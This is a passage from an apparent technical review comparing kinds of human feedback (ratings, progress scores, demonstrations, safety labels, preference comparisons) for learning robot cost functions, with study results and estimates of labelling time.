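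Ratings and progress scores mean different things. In a second online study, two groups of 18 people watched recordings of a robot making tea. In one recording, the robot dropped the cup at the start and went through most of the remaining motions without it. At the end, people gave this an average rating of 91 but a progress score of only 23. In another, the robot dropped the cup onto the table instead of placing it, then finished successfully. This run ended with a progress score of 89 and a rating of 63, compared with 92 and 95 for a perfect run.

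People also agreed more about progress than about ratings. In the recording with the failed task, the standard deviation between people averaged 15.6 points for progress and 28.3 for ratings. For the careless but successful run, it was 16.1 and 22.5. In a later study, 40 passers-by each demonstrated an ice-cream task with a game controller and then labelled their own attempt. The standard deviations were 11.6 and 25.5, although people were judging different attempts.

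Progress is therefore the more consistent label, but it isn't enough for learning what is dangerous, because a car that mounts the kerb and still reaches its destination has made full progress. The ratings varied more, but they did reflect the careless drop, which is the sort of event a safety cost has to include.

### Three ways to demonstrate

How long a demonstration takes depends heavily on the controls. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) had eight people teach a robot arm three tasks by guiding it with their hands, using a joystick, or making hand gestures in the air. The robot then replayed each of the 168 demonstrations, usually at least three times. The table shows the average length of a demonstration and the share of replays that succeeded.

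| Task | Guided by hand | Joystick | Gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a peg in a bowl | 17 s, 88% | 26 s, 99% | 38 s, 93% |
| Touch a point with a probe | 20 s, 83% | 39 s, 80% | 42 s, 72% |
| Wrap a cable | 24 s, 58% | 65 s, 53% | 75 s, 49% |

Dividing the time for a demonstration by the success rate gives roughly how long it takes to get one that works. For the cable, this is 41 seconds by hand, 123 with the joystick and 153 with gestures. For the peg, it is 20 seconds by hand and 26 with the joystick, even though the joystick was more reliable.

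People also found guiding the robot by hand less mentally demanding, at 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.9 for the joystick and 3.7 for gestures. The joystick required the least physical effort. Five of the eight participants had never guided a robot by hand before, so experience doesn't explain the advantage. With only eight people, though, the smaller differences may be due to chance.

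The failures were mostly slips, such as a bad grip or a misaligned probe, and seldom misunderstandings of the task. A program that treats every demonstration as expert behaviour may infer that the person wanted the probe to miss. In Yu and colleagues' ice-cream study, six of the 40 demonstrations failed. Many successful ones contained extra movements that a cost function learned from them might favour: 14 people shook the jar to check the robot's grip, and 17 poured out a few toppings first to check their aim.

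### Safety labels from one annotator

One small test used safe/unsafe labels from a person. Low and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged robot to stay upright for 150 steps, switching off its usual reward so that it learned only from the labels. An annotator watched each trajectory and marked whether the robot fell. Each of three training runs used 100 labelled trajectories, far fewer than the thousands in most of the simulated experiments.

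The annotator then judged ten new trajectories from each run without knowing which method had produced them. The robot stayed upright in 20 of 30 trajectories with TraCeS, 15 with Chirra and colleagues' method, and 10 when cost and threshold were estimated separately. These results show that a person's labels can train TraCeS, but the difference between 20 and 15 could easily be chance. Deciding whether a robot has fallen over is also much easier than deciding whether a car merged too aggressively, so annotators would probably disagree more about real driving.

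### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's answers fit the model, though researchers usually adjust the model instead. The two can differ because the usual model adds up the rewards within each clip, while people may judge whether the clip shows good decisions.

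The experiments use a game in which a delivery vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Suppose clip A shows three moves away from the destination that collect three coins, for a total of 0. Clip B shows three moves towards it with no coins, for a total of −3. A's total is 3 points higher. But A leaves the vehicle six moves further from the destination than B does, and those moves would lose 6 points, so B is better by 3 overall.

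With β = 1, a model based on totals predicts that people pick A 95% of the time, while a model based on regret (here, how far a clip falls short of the best possible decisions) predicts 5%. If a program assumes people compare totals when they are judging decisions, it will draw the wrong conclusion from their answers.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues first taught people the game's rewards, then tried three ways to influence how they compared clips. Showing the total reward or the regret next to each clip brought people's answers closer to the corresponding model (p < 0.01, with 39 to 43 people per group). Showing these values isn't practical outside an experiment, because it requires knowing the true reward.

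Training people to calculate either totals or regret also worked in the same game (p < 0.01). Each group had ten people, who each compared 50 pairs. In a new game, training on totals still had an effect, but training on regret didn't. The researchers suspect fatigue, since people trained on regret reported more trouble concentrating. Untrained people also already answered largely according to regret, which left less room for improvement.

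Changing the question takes almost no effort. In groups of nine, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers slightly towards totals (p < 0.05), but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect.

Most of these changes led to better learned rewards, but answers that fit the assumed model are not always the most useful. When people trained on totals compared clips from the same game, their answers led to worse learned rewards than those of untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity that remains when comparisons depend only on totals.

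People in these experiments also worked with rewards the researchers had given them, so the results can't show whether the same training would distort judgements about something people already care about, such as how close a car may pass a cyclist.

### Ten thousand labels in hours

These measurements can be used to roughly estimate how much human time Metz and colleagues' equal budgets would take. The comparison times come from Christiano and colleagues, the demonstration times from Vanc and colleagues, and the rating time from Yu and colleagues.

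| Kind of label | Time for one | Time for 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of clips lasting one or two seconds | 3–5 seconds | 8–14 hours |
| Demonstration, guided by hand | 17–24 seconds | 48–67 hours |
| Demonstration, joystick | 26–65 seconds | 73–181 hours |
| Rating of a robot's behaviour so far | 46 seconds | 129 hours |

At five seconds each, 10,000 comparisons take about 14 hours. In that time, a person could give about 2,600 hand-guided demonstrations of the probe task, or 1,100 ratings. A hand-guided demonstration is worth the time only if the program learns at least as much from it as from four to six comparisons. For a joystick demonstration, the figure is eight to thirteen comparisons. Either is possible, depending on how reliably people demonstrate.

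Comparisons are quick here because the clips are so short, so the table doesn't show that they always take less time. Watching two 20-second trajectories side by side would take at least 20 seconds, as long as guiding the arm through the probe task. Ratings look slow partly because people were following a longer task, and the 46 seconds may include more than choosing a number. Rating a single two-second clip might well be faster than comparing two.

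The figures don't apply to language models either. At 240 words a minute, a person needs two and a half minutes just to read two 300-word answers. Reading the answers for 10,000 comparisons would therefore take more than 400 hours. Deciding between them, checking facts, or going through the 14 categories of harm that Dai and colleagues used would add to this.

In a proper comparison, the same people would give every kind of feedback on the same task, for long enough to get tired. Researchers would measure the time per label and the error rate for corrections, descriptions, sliders and safe/unsafe labels, as well as the kinds in the table. They would then plot the quality of the learned cost function against minutes instead of queries. Recording when each question appears and when the person answers it would provide the times with almost no extra work.
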